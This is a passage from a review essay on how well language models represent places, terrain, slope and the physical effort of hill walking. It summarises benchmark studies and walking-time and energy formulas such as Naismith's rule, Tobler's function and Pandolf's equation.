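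The researchers withheld 20% of the pairs of places and asked the model about them. Its distances were wrong by 0.11% on average. When they withheld 60%, the average error was only 2.63%. A probe trained on most of the places located the rest to within 1.2 km on average, compared with 39 km before the training.

This is strong evidence that a language model can turn pairwise statements into something close to a coordinate map, because the model could not have stored the answers for the withheld pairs. But the model had much more information than a walker, who may have two sentences about a hut. If the researchers used every pair, even the smallest training set described each place relative to about 400 others. Xia and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not analyse how the model uses the readable positions when it answers.

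In the second stage, they trained the model on the fastest routes between places. They left out all routes between any two of a set of 200 places, but included routes between those places and others. The model found exactly the right route between two of the 200 places in 83.6% of cases.

They then repeated the training without any routes to or from the 200 places, so those places appeared only in the first stage. The model never produced the exact route, but its routes ended about 10 km from the destination on average, compared with about 50 km for a model that had skipped the first stage. Learning the layout evidently helped the model head in the right direction, but not find the right roads.

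The model was also bad at recovering from mistakes. Xia and colleagues took routes it had got right, changed one step in each, and let it continue.

| Change to one step | Next road correct | Average distance from the destination at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0 km |
| Different road | 12% | 27 km |
| Different length | 59% | 20 km |
| Opposite direction | 44% | 56 km |

Recovery was better at points where the training routes often turned, and the researchers conclude that the model's knowledge of the roads was fragmented. The taxi networks trained on shortest routes failed in much the same way. However, Beckmann and colleagues showed that a network can also take wrong turns because it has lost track of its position. Xia and colleagues mention this possibility, which their test cannot rule out. The model also lost its general language abilities during training, so it could not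 have given advice about a walk.

### Layouts described in a prompt

In ordinary use, a model gets no extra training on a new place and has to work from the user's description of the layout in the prompt. Qin and colleagues studied how 11 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, store relations they have just read. They gave the models prompts such as "Alice has daughter Beth; Beth has daughter Carol", followed by a question about Alice and Carol. The 14 problem types included family trees and orderings by age, but no geography. Models with more than about 10 billion parameters could usually infer the unstated relation, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names.

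To test whether the models stored links or positions, the researchers mixed activations from two prompts. In the second prompt, Beth was Alice's mother instead of her daughter, but Carol was still Beth's daughter. The researchers ran the models on the first prompt but replaced the activations for the statement about Carol with those from the second prompt.

The swap should leave Carol as Alice's granddaughter if those activations contain only the link from Beth to Carol, but make her Alice's sister if they contain her position in the whole family. The models mostly still treated Carol as the granddaughter, which is evidence that the activations contain only the link. In the walking example, this is like the lake moving with the hut when somebody corrects the hut's position.

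In some conditions, however, especially with family trees, the answers shifted towards the relation in the second prompt, so the models sometimes also recorded something like a position. The finding may not extend to places, because kilometres and compass directions can be added up as numbers, which might lead a model to calculate positions as it reads. Storing links would not be a defect, since a model that finds the right links and writes out the addition can still get 5 km for the distance to the lake.

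Qin and colleagues also found that models used separate stored entries to answer a question and its reverse. They edited a few of these entries and got models to answer that Alice's daughter was Beth but that Beth's mother was Daisy. A model that stored places the same way could contradict itself about which of two villages is further east if one of the entries were faulty.

The evidence that language models represent positions comes mainly from models given descriptions of objects in a scene. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* reports that a small Llama 3.2 model's representations of spatial directions can be added together. The sum of "above" and "right" pointed nearly the same way as the model's own representation of "diagonally above and to the right", and the average difference across four such diagonals was 6°.

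That figure comes from a reduced space of a few dimensions, which the researchers extracted because it captured the spatial directions. The difference was 67° in the full activations. To move an object, the researchers added a direction to the activations at the last token before the answer. They counted the move as a success if the model produced the intended word. The intervention may therefore have made the word "left" more likely without moving anything in an imagined layout.

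*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* tested models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks: combining relations between objects, tracking a heading through several turns, and calculating a position after a series of moves. The models had to answer with a single token, so they could not write out their working. In English, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model's accuracy was 49% on relations, 28% on headings and 62% on positions.

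The best probes for that model reached an R² of about 0.37 for relations, 0.40 for positions and zero for headings. These scores are far below the 0.91 that Gurnee and Tegmark found for the locations of real places, but those places had appeared many times in their models' training data, whereas the models here processed an invented problem only once. The encoded information did affect the answers. When the researchers replaced activations in the middle layers with those for a different position, the answers moved towards that position.

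The researchers found little sign that the model used one map for all three tasks. Only 12% to 18% of the spatial features they identified were shared between tasks. They also found that many errors in the position task were arithmetical, so writing out the steps should help. Their results better describe a small model answering in one step than a current reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, for example, was nearly perfect on most of Cohn and Blackwell's compass scenes.

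*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents MentalMap, the broadest test of behaviour. The benchmark describes rooms and objects from 100 simulated houses in eight languages. Some questions only require the model to find a stated fact. Viewpoint questions require it to convert between, say, north and "on your left", or to work out what changes when the observer turns. Others require it to update the scene after an action, or to write the scene out as a graph, a list of objects and the links between them. The table shows English scores for some of the 13 models tested. The graph scores include partial credit.

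| | Viewpoint | Updating | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32% | 52% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 26% | 57% | 71% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29% | 71% | 88% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 56% | 96% |
| People without notes | 0% | 42% | not tested |

The models did well when they had to list links and badly when they had to take up a viewpoint. This is consistent with a system that stores relations roughly as stated, although the tasks also differ in other ways and are scored differently. The viewpoint questions are the practical ones for a walker, who may read that a lake is north of a hut but needs to know whether to turn left out of the door to reach it.

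Asking models to write out their reasoning raised DeepSeek's viewpoint score from 10% to 43% but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's by 16 percentage points. It also often worsened performance on the graph task, because many models stopped producing output in the required format.

In a pilot, Pan and colleagues tested at least three native speakers in each of eight languages, without allowing notes, and nobody answered a single viewpoint question correctly. They conclude that both people and models have difficulty holding a scene in memory from text alone. That explanation is plausible for people but less so for models, which can draw on every word of the prompt as they answer. The sample was also small, and skipped questions counted as wrong. The zero scores could equally mean that the questions were too hard or too confusing to measure anything in people. Still, the pilot shows that the models' low viewpoint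 scores are not evidence that they lack an ability any human reader would have shown on the same test. Pan and colleagues predict that giving models a place to keep notes would raise their average viewpoint score from about 14% to between 35% and 50%, but they have not yet run that experiment.

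## What models know about terrain

To judge a hill walk, a person or a model needs to know about the terrain, which a map of only positions and links leaves out. Terrain includes elevation, slope, relief and the type of surface, such as grass, gravel, bog or loose rock. Slope depends on the route up the hill. Relief is the difference between the highest and lowest ground in an area, so it can be very small on a high plateau.

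A model could easily give a mountain's height correctly but not the gradient of a path on it. The height is a single number that encyclopaedias, guidebooks and newspapers repeat. When Roberts and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the heights of the world's 300 tallest mountains, its average error was 0.07%, or about 5 m for a peak of 7,000 m. The gradient of a path depends on the elevations of at least two points along it and the distance between them, and people rarely write down those elevations.

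Two routes between the same points can also differ greatly in steepness. *Gridnberg* (2026), a dataset of walking routes in New York, includes a 1.76 km route on Staten Island whose steepest stretch has a slope of 35.5%. An alternative only 5.5% longer has no stretch steeper than 14.2%. The total climb calculated for a route depends on which elevation points are counted. For the shorter route, adding up the rises between the ends of each street segment gives 48 m, while including the points in between gives 61 m. Measured data can also be wrong. One stretch in Morningside Heights has a listed slope of 209% (about 64°), which is implausible for a walkway. Such values can arise where the elevation data mix the height of the ground with that of a bridge deck.

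### Elevation from coordinates

In 2023, Roberts and colleagues ran what seems to be the first test of a language model's elevation knowledge away from famous summits. They drew three straight lines across the Alps and northern Italy and asked GPT-4 for the elevation at ten evenly spaced points on each. The answers roughly followed the real terrain but were not very accurate and changed with the wording of the question. In their example, the points are about 37 km apart, close enough to show where the Alps begin but too far apart to show the shape of any one hill.

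In 2025, Abbasi and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the elevation of 840 points spaced 10 km apart across all of Austria. They had used the same points for the question about states. They asked about each point five times and compared the median answer with official elevation data.

| | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Average underestimate | 114 m | 44 m |
| Standard deviation of the errors | 344 m | 394 m |
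| Largest underestimate | 1,314 m | 1,765 m |
| Largest overestimate | 1,240 m | 1,781 m |

Both models got the broad topography right. Their typical error, which combines the average error and the spread, was about 362 m for GPT-4o and 396 m for Gemini. Gemini had the smaller average underestimate, but overestimates and underestimates cancel out in an average.

These figures probably exaggerate the models' errors. Abbasi and colleagues asked for the elevation at a point but compared the answer with the median elevation of a 10 km grid cell. In the Alps one cell can contain both a valley floor and a summit far above it, so a correct answer could count as a large error. They don't estimate how much of the spread comes from this. They also don't say how well somebody would do by giving Austria's average elevation every time, which makes it hard to judge how much the models know. Both models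 are also old.

### From elevation to slope

Suppose a model estimates a climb by subtracting the elevation at the foot from the elevation at the top. If both figures are 114 m too low, the error cancels and the climb is correct. The scatter in the errors does not cancel in the same way. Let σ be the standard deviation of the error at each end, and ρ the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. The standard deviation of the error in the climb is then

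σ_climb = √(σ² + σ² − 2ρσ²) = σ · √(2(1 − ρ))

With GPT-4o's error of 344 m, and assuming the errors are unrelated, this comes to 486 m. For the walk with a true climb of 900 m, an estimate off by one standard deviation would be 414 m or 1,386 m. Over 6 km, the estimated average slope would be 7% or 23% instead of 15%, so it can't be used to distinguish a gentle walk from a very steep one.

But the errors at two nearby points are probably related. If a model underestimates the elevation of a whole district by 300 m, the mistake affects the foot and top of a climb equally and cancels out. If the errors at the two points have a correlation of 0.9, the error in the climb falls from 486 m to 154 m. Some evidence suggests that models treat nearby coordinates alike. *GPSBench* reports that shifting coordinates at random, with a standard deviation of up to 1 km, did not change how accurately models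 matched them to places.

But a coarse sense of location can also make the estimate of a climb worse. If the foot of the hill is at 600 m and the summit at 1,500 m, a model that gives the district's typical elevation, 1,000 m, for both will be 400 m too high at the foot and 500 m too low at the top, and will estimate the 900 m climb as zero. A model that blurs the terrain in this way overestimates the elevation of valleys and underestimates that of summits, so it makes climbs too small even if it gets the average elevation right. The Austrian test can't show whether this effect outweighs the cancelling of shared errors, because its points are 10 km apart. Asking models for the elevations at the foot and top of a few hundred real paths would show which effect is larger.

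Slope is even harder to estimate over short stretches. A 15% slope over 100 m is a climb of only 15 m. If the elevation at each end is off by 5 m and the errors are unrelated, the climb is off by about 7 m, and the estimated slope could be 8% or 22%. A model is therefore unlikely to estimate the slope of the steepest part of a path accurately unless somebody has described it.

A well-known hill is an easier case. If the model has learned that the car park is at 600 m and the summit at 1,500 m, it can calculate the climb without a map of the terrain in between.

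### Temperatures on high ground

A test of climate knowledge gives some indirect evidence of what models know about elevation. In *Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues (2025) asked models for the average July temperature at 15,395 points on land, one degree apart. Air usually cools by roughly 6.5 °C per kilometre of height, so a model that ignored elevation should give temperatures that are too warm in the mountains. The table shows results for two of the best models. A positive bias means the answers were too warm on average.

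| Elevation | Share of points | GPT-5: typical error | GPT-5: bias | GPT-OSS-120B: typical error | GPT-OSS-120B: bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.9 °C | −0.1 °C | 3.1 °C | −1.4 °C |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.1 °C | +1.5 °C | 3.4 °C | +0.2 °C |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.5 °C | +7.3 °C | 5.6 °C | +3.0 °C |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.7 °C | +10.6 °C | 7.4 °C | +5.1 °C |
| Above 4,000 m | 1.5% | 11.3 °C | +9.5 °C | 9.5 °C | +5.7 °C |

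For places between 2,500 and 3,000 m, GPT-5 gave temperatures that would have been about right for ground 1,600 m lower. This would be expected if the models underestimated the elevation of high ground, as they did in Austria, or didn't lower their temperatures enough to account for it.

There are other explanations, though. The errors were particularly large in Greenland and Tibet, where few people live and write about the weather. Greenland's ice sheet is also cold for reasons other than its height. The question named a nearby town if there was one, and mountain towns tend to be in valleys, so a model may have given the town's temperature instead of the point's. Finally, a model might be able to give a place's elevation but not use it when asked about temperature. Asking for both elevation and temperature at the same points would help to separate these possibilities.

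The same study suggests that the Austrian test, which gave only coordinates, was harder than the questions walkers ask. When Kuznetsov and colleagues left out the names of the country, region and town, the typical temperature error rose by 27% on average. For GPT-5-mini it rose from 3.7 to 5.6 °C. Models may well estimate a hill's elevation better from its name than from its coordinates.

### Aerial photographs and contour maps

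Most tests of elevation and slope for models from late 2026 use images. *HeightProg* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) has 2,889 questions about aerial photographs of one-square-kilometre areas in Switzerland and France. Most concern buildings, trees and views, but 512 are about terrain. These ask what an area's average elevation is, which of four areas is lowest, or how three areas rank from steepest to flattest. The correct answers come from laser measurements made from aircraft.

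Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 62.1% of all the questions correctly and GPT-6.1 Terra 60.2%. Always giving the most common answer to each type of question would score 33.0%. GPT-6.1 Terra's score rose to 74.2% when it received estimates of the relevant heights, elevations, slopes and other quantities along with the photograph.

They also built a system in which a small language model, without seeing the photograph, turns each question into a short program that runs on elevation data and estimates of building and tree heights. This system scored 72.6%. It got about 165 more of the 512 terrain questions right than GPT-6.1 Terra did, which accounts for 5.7 points of its lead. A photograph from directly above shows very little of the ground's elevation, so it's not surprising that the elevation data were more useful. The system still had trouble with slope, because its public elevation data have a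 resolution of only 30 m.

A contour map shows elevation with lines that each join points of equal height. Some lines carry a printed figure, and closely spaced lines mean steep ground. *TerraArt* (Kawakatsu, Ly and Takasu, 2026) tested whether models connect each figure to the right line. In its artificial maps, a point A lies inside two rings, each with its height printed on it. The model has to say whether A is higher or lower than most of the ground around it, which it can work out by comparing the heights of the rings. Each map has two versions with the same lines and figures, and the only difference is which ring's figure is printed closer to A.

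| | Figure nearest A is on the inner ring | Figure nearest A is on the outer ring |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 96% | 48% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 82% | 21% |

Guessing would score 50%, so Luna's 21% means it usually attached the nearest number to the wrong ring. In a blind check that covered these maps and several other kinds of figure, two of the researchers gave 107 correct answers out of 108. They knew what the test was about, so their score is little guide to how ordinary map readers would do, but it shows that the maps were legible. Enlarging the area around A raised GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the harder version to 99%, Fable's to 93% and Opus's to 81%. A walker who uploads a map would therefore probably get better answers by cropping it to the relevant part.

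The researchers also drew made-up trails on maps of real Japanese terrain and asked whether each trail crossed the contour line at a given elevation. Changing which label was printed near the trail significantly lowered the accuracy of seven of ten open models, and Gemma 4 31B fell from 83% to 37%. They did not give this test to the GPT or Claude models.

This error may be less common on ordinary maps. Kawakatsu and colleagues used standard plotting software to label maps of random parts of Japan. For 78% of the points inside a labelled ring, the nearest number belonged to some line other than the innermost labelled ring, but for only 6% of the points was that line the next labelled one outward, as in their test. At a sample of points on these maps where the nearest number was misleading, only one of the ten open models did significantly worse than at other points.

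### Slope and ground from a photograph

A walker is more likely to have a photograph taken from the path than from the air. For *Can VLMs Reliably Assess Sidewalk Accessibility Attributes from Pedestrian-Level Imagery?*, Lieu, Cadoni and colleagues (2026) photographed 514 stretches of pavement in Seoul from a height of 1 m and measured their slopes with instruments. They then asked four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, to estimate the slope in the walking direction, 30 times for each photograph.

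The range that held the middle 90% of a model's answers contained the measured slope for only 33% of the photographs for GPT-5.2 and 36% for Gemini. Close agreement among answers did not indicate accuracy, as with Gemini's tightly clustered but wrong coordinates for the monument in Innsbruck. Among the quarter of photographs on which a model's answers agreed most closely, the range missed the measured slope in 53% to 85% of cases, depending on the model.

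The researchers then used half of the photographs to work out how much wider the ranges had to be to contain the true slope 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with a range of about ±3.6°, which is very wide for a pavement, since the Korean limit is normally 3.2°. The photographs also added little. The measured slopes averaged almost zero, with a standard deviation of 2.6°, so if they follow a bell curve, a range of ±4.3° around level would contain 90% of them without the photographs. If GPT-5.2 were equally accurate on a hill, a path it estimated at 15% could have a slope of about 9% to 21%.

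Lieu and colleagues suggest that perspective makes gentle slopes look flat in pictures taken along the path. They did not ask people to estimate the slopes from the same photographs, so the study can't show whether the models did worse than a person would. People misjudge steepness too, even when standing in front of the hill.

The models did no better at grading the condition of the surface, which one researcher had graded from A (very good) to E (very poor). Gemini's most frequent answer matched the researcher's grade for 62% of the photographs, and GPT-5.2's matched for 21%. Always answering A would have matched 80%. GPT-5.2 usually gave B to pavement the researcher had graded A. Only one person did the grading, so some of the mismatch may come from a difference in standards.

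*Towards Zero-Shot Terrain Traversability Estimation* (Germann, Mints and Neubert, 2025) reports a study in which seven people looked at pictures of 254 puddles, streams and other patches of water. They rated how easily each of two robots could get across, from 1 (smooth) to 4 (impassable). The standard deviation of their ratings was below 1.0 in most cases, which the researchers call a reasonable level of consensus. This is a loose standard, because seven people choosing ratings at random would also typically have a standard deviation of about 1.0.

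GPT-4o matched these ratings poorly. Its F1 score was at most 0.51 out of 1 for any of the four ratings. F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives a rating with how many of the cases deserving that rating it finds. Germann and colleagues don't report how one of the seven people would score against the other six, so it is unclear how far this is below human agreement. The task is hard partly because a photograph often doesn't show how deep the water is or how firm the ground is underneath, so people have to guess too.

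## Physical effort and how well models estimate it

Someone who knows a path's exact length, climb and surface still has to estimate the effort of walking it. Effort can mean the energy a walk uses, the time it takes or how hard it feels. Physiologists calculate energy use from the oxygen a person consumes, while felt exertion is measured by people's own ratings. All three usually rise together, so walkers tend to use time to estimate the other two. But they can move in opposite directions, as they do on the way down a hill.

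### Two rules for walking time

The best-known rule comes from the Scottish mountaineer William Naismith, who published it in 1892. Wood, Mackaness and colleagues (2023), in *Improved prediction of hiking speeds using a data driven approach*, put it in metric units as about 5 km/h, plus 10 minutes for every 100 m of ascent. If D is the route distance in kilometres and H is the climb in metres, the time in minutes is

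T = 12D + H/10

The hill walk covers 12 km and climbs 900 m, so it takes 144 + 90 = 234 minutes, or 3 h 54 min. The same distance on the flat would take 2 h 24 min. The rule treats descents as level ground.

The geographer Waldo Tobler's function, from 1993, gives a speed instead:

W = 6 · exp(−3.5 · |S + 0.05|)

W is in km/h, and S is the slope, which is positive uphill and negative downhill. The speed peaks at 6 km/h on a 5% descent and falls as the ground gets steeper in either direction. On the way up, S is 0.15, which gives 2.98 km/h and 2 h 1 min. On the way down, S is −0.15, which gives 4.23 km/h and 1 h 25 min. The total is 3 h 26 min, 28 minutes less than by Naismith's rule.

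The two rules' estimates differ much more if the climb is uneven. If the first 4 km are level and the next 2 km climb at a 45% gradient, Naismith's rule still gives 3 h 54 min, because the total distance and ascent are the same. Tobler's function gives about 4 h 51 min.

Both rules also turn errors about terrain into errors about time. If a model's estimate of the climb is off by 486 m, as it could be with GPT-4o's elevation errors in Austria, the time from Naismith's rule is off by about 49 minutes. The estimate for the hill walk could then be anywhere from 3 h 5 min to 4 h 43 min with Naismith's rule, or from 2 h 35 min to 4 h 33 min with Tobler's function, and a walker who relied on it might not get back before dark.

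### What the simple rules miss

Wood and colleagues tested these rules against GPS tracks covering almost 88,000 km in England and Wales. They removed drives to the start and breaks of more than 30 seconds, and split the tracks into sections of at least 50 m. Then they fitted their own formula:

v = exp(a + bφ + cθ + dθ²)

Here v is the speed in km/h, θ is the angle of the path in the direction of travel and φ is the angle of the hillside. The angles differ when a path slants across a steep slope. A level path along a 30° hillside has a θ of zero, so Naismith's rule and Tobler's function treat it as flat ground, but people walk more slowly on it. The numbers a, b, c and d depend on the surface and on whether anything taller than 10 cm, such as heather or gorse, is in the way. Off the path, such obstacles slow walkers by about 0.6 km/h on level ground.

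The table applies each method to the hill walk. For Wood and colleagues' formula, it assumes an unpaved path straight up an 8.5° hillside (a 15% slope). Because of rounding, the total can differ by a minute from the sum of the parts.

| | Up | Down | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km/h throughout | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 24 min |
| Naismith | 2 h 42 min | 1 h 12 min | 3 h 54 min |
| Tobler | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 25 min | 3 h 26 min |
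| Wood and colleagues | 1 h 40 min | 1 h 25 min | 3 h 4 min |

If the same path slants across a 30° hillside, Wood and colleagues' formula gives 3 h 20 min. If there is no path and the vegetation is taller than 10 cm, it gives 3 h 28 min. Walkers who use Tobler's function off the path usually multiply the speed by 0.6, which makes the walk 5 h 43 min. Wood and colleagues found that this correction is too large.

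On individual sections, their formula's typical error was 1.10 km/h, compared with 1.27 for Naismith and 1.24 for Tobler. They fitted the formula to these tracks, which gives it an advantage, but its R² was still only 0.09, so slope and ground explained very little of the variation in speed. Much of the rest presumably comes from the walkers, the weather and the purpose of the walk. Naismith's R² was −0.22, which is worse than predicting the average speed for every section.

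For whole routes, the new formula was no better than the old rules. Every method had an average error between 13.5% and 15.5%. Wood and colleagues believe this is because Naismith's rule overestimates the time for ascents and underestimates it for descents, so the errors cancel. On the hill walk they would only partly cancel, because Naismith's rule gives 62 minutes more than the new formula for the ascent and only 13 minutes less for the descent. The rule may have done well on whole routes mainly because most of the walking was gentle, with about 82% of the distance on paved roads and about 98% on slopes of less than 10°.

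An error of 15% on a four-hour walk is 36 minutes, so nobody should expect a language model to predict a stranger's walking time to within ten minutes, even with perfect information about the path.

Knowing who is walking can matter more than choosing the right rule. Watmough, Hagdorn and colleagues (2022), in *Using open-source data to construct 20 metre resolution maps*, estimated walking times to health centres in four African countries. They assumed speeds of 5 km/h on main roads, 3.5 on paths, 3 on grassland and 1.5 among trees, then adjusted for slope. They cut these speeds by 22% for adults with children, because an earlier study had found that parents slow down by about that much. With their figures for paths, the hill walk takes about 3 h 49 min for an adult alone and 4 h 54 min for an adult with a child.

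### The energy cost of slopes and loads

*Energy cost of walking and running at extreme uphill and downhill slopes* (Minetti, Moia and colleagues, 2002) measured the energy ten elite mountain runners used to walk and run on a treadmill at slopes of up to 45%, both uphill and downhill. The researchers collected the runners' breath and calculated the energy used beyond what the body needs at rest. The table shows the lowest energy use for walking at some of these slopes, in joules per kilogram of body weight for each metre travelled.

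| −20% | −10% | Level | +10% | +20% | +30% | +45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 0.81 | 1.64 | 4.68 | 8.07 | 11.29 | 17.33 |

They did not test a 15% gradient, but the midpoints between the neighbouring values are about 6.4 uphill and 1.1 downhill. A 70 kg walker would use about 2,680 kJ going up and 440 kJ coming down, or roughly 750 kilocalories in all. Walking twelve kilometres on level ground would take about 330 kilocalories. The hill more than doubles the energy used but, according to Tobler's function, increases the walking time by only 44%.

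By Tobler's function, walking 6 km down a 15% slope takes 14 minutes longer than walking 6 km on the flat, but by Minetti and colleagues' figures it uses about a third less energy. Walking downhill still takes energy because muscles use it to maintain force as well as to do work, as Jessup, Kelly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting the Metabolic Costs of Uphill and Downhill Walking*. Someone with a bad knee may also find the descent the hardest part of the day.

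People can feel different levels of exertion even when they spend the same time and energy. Walking up the hill at Tobler's speed takes about 15 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute, on top of the roughly 3.5 used at rest. Minetti and colleagues' athletes could take in at most 69, so the climb would use just over a quarter of their capacity. Someone with a maximum of 30 would need more than 60% of it to keep up with them, and would probably find the climb harder.

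A steeper path does not always take more effort either. Minetti and colleagues conclude that gaining a given height takes the least energy on a slope of about 25% to 28%. A 3 km path that climbs 900 m at 30% would therefore take slightly less energy than the 6 km path at 15%. The formula from the GPS tracks gives a similar limit for time, with zigzagging faster than going straight up on slopes above about 14° to 16°, or 25% to 29%. A model that ranks paths by steepness alone would get the effort wrong in such cases.

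For walkers with a load, the classic formula is the one Kent Pandolf and colleagues published in 1977:

M = 1.5W + 2.0(W + L)(L/W)² + η(W + L)(1.5V² + 0.35VG)

M is the rate of energy use in watts, and W and L are the weights of the walker and the load in kilograms. V is the speed in metres per second, and G is the slope in percent. The factor η depends on the ground and is 1 for a hard, smooth surface. A 70 kg walker going up the hill at Tobler's speed uses about 481 watts without a load and 570 watts, or 18% more, with a 15 kg load.

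Pandolf and colleagues developed the equation for level and uphill walking, and it fails on descents. With G at −15 and Tobler's downhill speed, it gives about −180 watts, as if the walker were gaining energy. Recognizing that this result is absurd takes some understanding of walking, not just arithmetic.

How people carry the load matters too. *Predicting the metabolic cost of walking while wearing explosive ordnance disposal protective clothing* reports that Pandolf's formula underestimated the energy used by seven men in bomb-disposal suits at every speed tested. *Modeling the Metabolic Costs of Heavy Military Backpacking* presents a successor to that formula, which was more accurate than two existing formulas for loads of up to 66% of body weight. Its load term grows with the 1.36th power of the load, so doubling the load multiplies that term by about 2.6. The researchers leave other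 kinds of load, and more surfaces and slopes, for future work. *Validity of energy expenditure from combined accelerometry and heart rate* reports that the method's estimates agreed moderately with measured energy use in sedentary adults with overweight or mild obesity.

These formulas are strong evidence against premise 2 where effort means time or energy. The measurements required people's bodies, but anyone can use the resulting tables and equations without having walked up a hill. It is less clear how well text conveys how exertion feels. Models' ratings of how much words involve the feet and legs matched people's ratings only weakly.

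### Reciting, applying and supplying

A model may recite a rule for walking time, apply it to figures in the question, or supply the figures itself. Reciting is the easiest, because many hillwalking websites give Naismith's rule. Applying the rule takes one multiplication, one division and one addition, which current models should be able to do. Recognising when a rule doesn't fit is harder, as with Pandolf's equation on a descent. A wrong answer of "two hours" could come from a failure at any of these steps, so a test has to distinguish between them.

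No published evaluation appears to compare current chat models' estimates of walking time, load or energy expenditure with measurements. *Do Sentence Transformers Learn Quasi-Geospatial Concepts from General Text?* (Ilyankou, Lipani and colleagues, 2024) comes closest, but it tested older and much simpler models. It used five embedding models to match 496,723 British walking routes with 20 queries such as "what is a walk for a beginner hiker".

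The researchers described each route using a template that gave the route's length, total climb and steepness, so the models did not have to supply any figures. They then ranked the routes by how closely their descriptions matched each query. They had no list of correct answers, so they judged the results by whether the top routes were generally as long, short, flat or steep as the query called for.

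One model matched "a beginner hiker" and "a person with limited mobility" with shorter, flatter routes, and "someone who likes climbing uphill" with steeper ones. But most of the models matched "someone seeking greater challenges" with shorter, flatter routes. Three models trained further on the same questions and answers disagreed about a walk "that can be completed in an hour". One ranked short routes highest, another ranked the routes in nearly the reverse order, and the third's top routes were about as long as the average route, over 11 km.

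By Naismith's rule, an hour is enough for at most 5 km, so two of the three models failed at a very basic judgement. This is weak evidence about chatbots, because embedding models can't write out a calculation. They compare the general meaning of two texts, which is a poor way to compare an hour with a number of kilometres. The experiment shows that a model can handle the vocabulary of difficulty ("beginner", "uphill") without connecting a distance to a time.

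### Tests of weight, force and quantity

Broader tests of physical reasoning give some indirect evidence. For several years the standard one was PIQA (Physical IQA), from 2020. The model chooses which of two options makes more physical sense, usually in questions about how to use everyday objects, and it can pass without estimating any quantities.

PIQA is also a weak guide to other abilities. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, compared 23 open models' scores on PIQA and three other common-sense benchmarks with their scores on eight other tasks. After controlling for model size and general ability, they found that the benchmarks consistently helped predict scores on only a few of these tasks. One of those tasks involves tracking the physical state of objects through a story, but they found little evidence that physical benchmarks are especially good at predicting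 performance on physical tasks.

Results from more recent tests are mixed. In the language-based part of *WorldBench* (2026), which includes a scene where a vase and a knot collide in the air and fall, five models scored only slightly above chance, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with 49.72%. *PhysicsMind* (2026) asks questions about images, and guessing would get about 25%. GPT-5 got 70% on both centres of mass and levers, while OpenAI's smaller o4-mini got 85% on Newton's first law. These models are no longer the newest, and lever problems are weak evidence of how well a model can estimate the effort of walking uphill for two hours.

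A test of weight estimation bears more directly on whether models can apply the figures they have. In *PhysCaP* (2026), a vision-language model estimated the weight of five objects that a robot had lifted. With only a picture, its estimates were off by 152 g on average. Adding the robot's joint torques raised the average error to 193 g, adding the object's name instead raised it to 217 g, and adding both lowered it to 135 g. None of these changes was statistically significant.

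The researchers conclude that the model lacked both information and the ability to turn physical measurements into accurate estimates. That conclusion may be too strong. Calculating an object's weight from the forces in a robot's joints also requires the shape and weight of the arm, so the raw readings may not have been enough. Five objects is also a very small sample. Walking time is easier to estimate in this respect, because the rules for it require only a distance and a climb.

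### Knowing how far off an estimate may be

Even the best formulas miss by half an hour or so, so a good answer about how long a walk takes should include a range. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models' ranges are wide enough. It used Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities few people know, such as the force on a tennis ball served at 120 mph (about a thousand newtons). The models had to give a range with, for example, a 99% chance of containing the answer.

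These ranges contained the true answer only about 65% of the time. GPT-4o mini's ranges contained it 63% of the time when the prompt asked for 90% certainty and 64% when it asked for 99%, so asking for more certainty hardly helped. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model produces ranges as if from only part of its distribution of possible answers, leaving out the extremes. They widened the ranges by an amount calculated from a separate set of questions, much as Lieu and colleagues did for pavement slopes. The share of ranges containing the true answer then came close to the target.

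The models were small and are now old, and the scoring was far too coarse for walking times because the benchmark records each answer as the nearest power of ten. Measured by ratio, 3.9 hours rounds to 10, so "ten hours" would count as correct for the hill walk. The remedy could still work for walks if those used to set the extra width resemble the one in question. A correction learned from walks on paved roads, for example, would be too small for a ridge in snow.

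### Time and money

Yan, Liu and Yin (2025), in *Valuing Time in Silicon*, studied how much GPT-4o would pay to save time on a journey. They asked it to imagine being a driver with a particular income, age, sex, education and reason for travelling, and to rank 13 ways of making a trip. They gave the price and duration of each option and said whether there would be trucks on the road. For example, one option took 40 minutes and was free, and another took 10 minutes and cost $2.

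From the rankings, the researchers estimated how attractive each option was:

U = β_cost · cost + β_time · time + β_truck · truck + ε

The β values are weights, "truck" is 1 if there are trucks and 0 otherwise, and ε stands for random variation. Dividing β_time by β_cost gives the value of time. If an extra minute reduces an option's appeal as much as an extra 13 cents does, the value is about $7.80 an hour.

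GPT-4o's choices implied an average value of time of $7.92 an hour when it was given the options from an earlier study of people. The people's values, adjusted for inflation, ranged from $6.02 to $10.56. As with people, the value was higher for business trips than for leisure trips, and higher for drivers with higher incomes. But income made less difference than it does for people. Raising the imagined wage from $15 to $50 an hour increased the value of time only from $6.74 to $8.77. The value also rose when the researchers made all the options more expensive, an effect that other researchers have found in people.

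This result is not evidence of knowledge about physical effort, because every option stated how long the trip would take. GPT-4o had to weigh minutes against dollars, which it could do without knowing how far someone can drive in 40 minutes. The trips were also by car, so they involved little physical effort.

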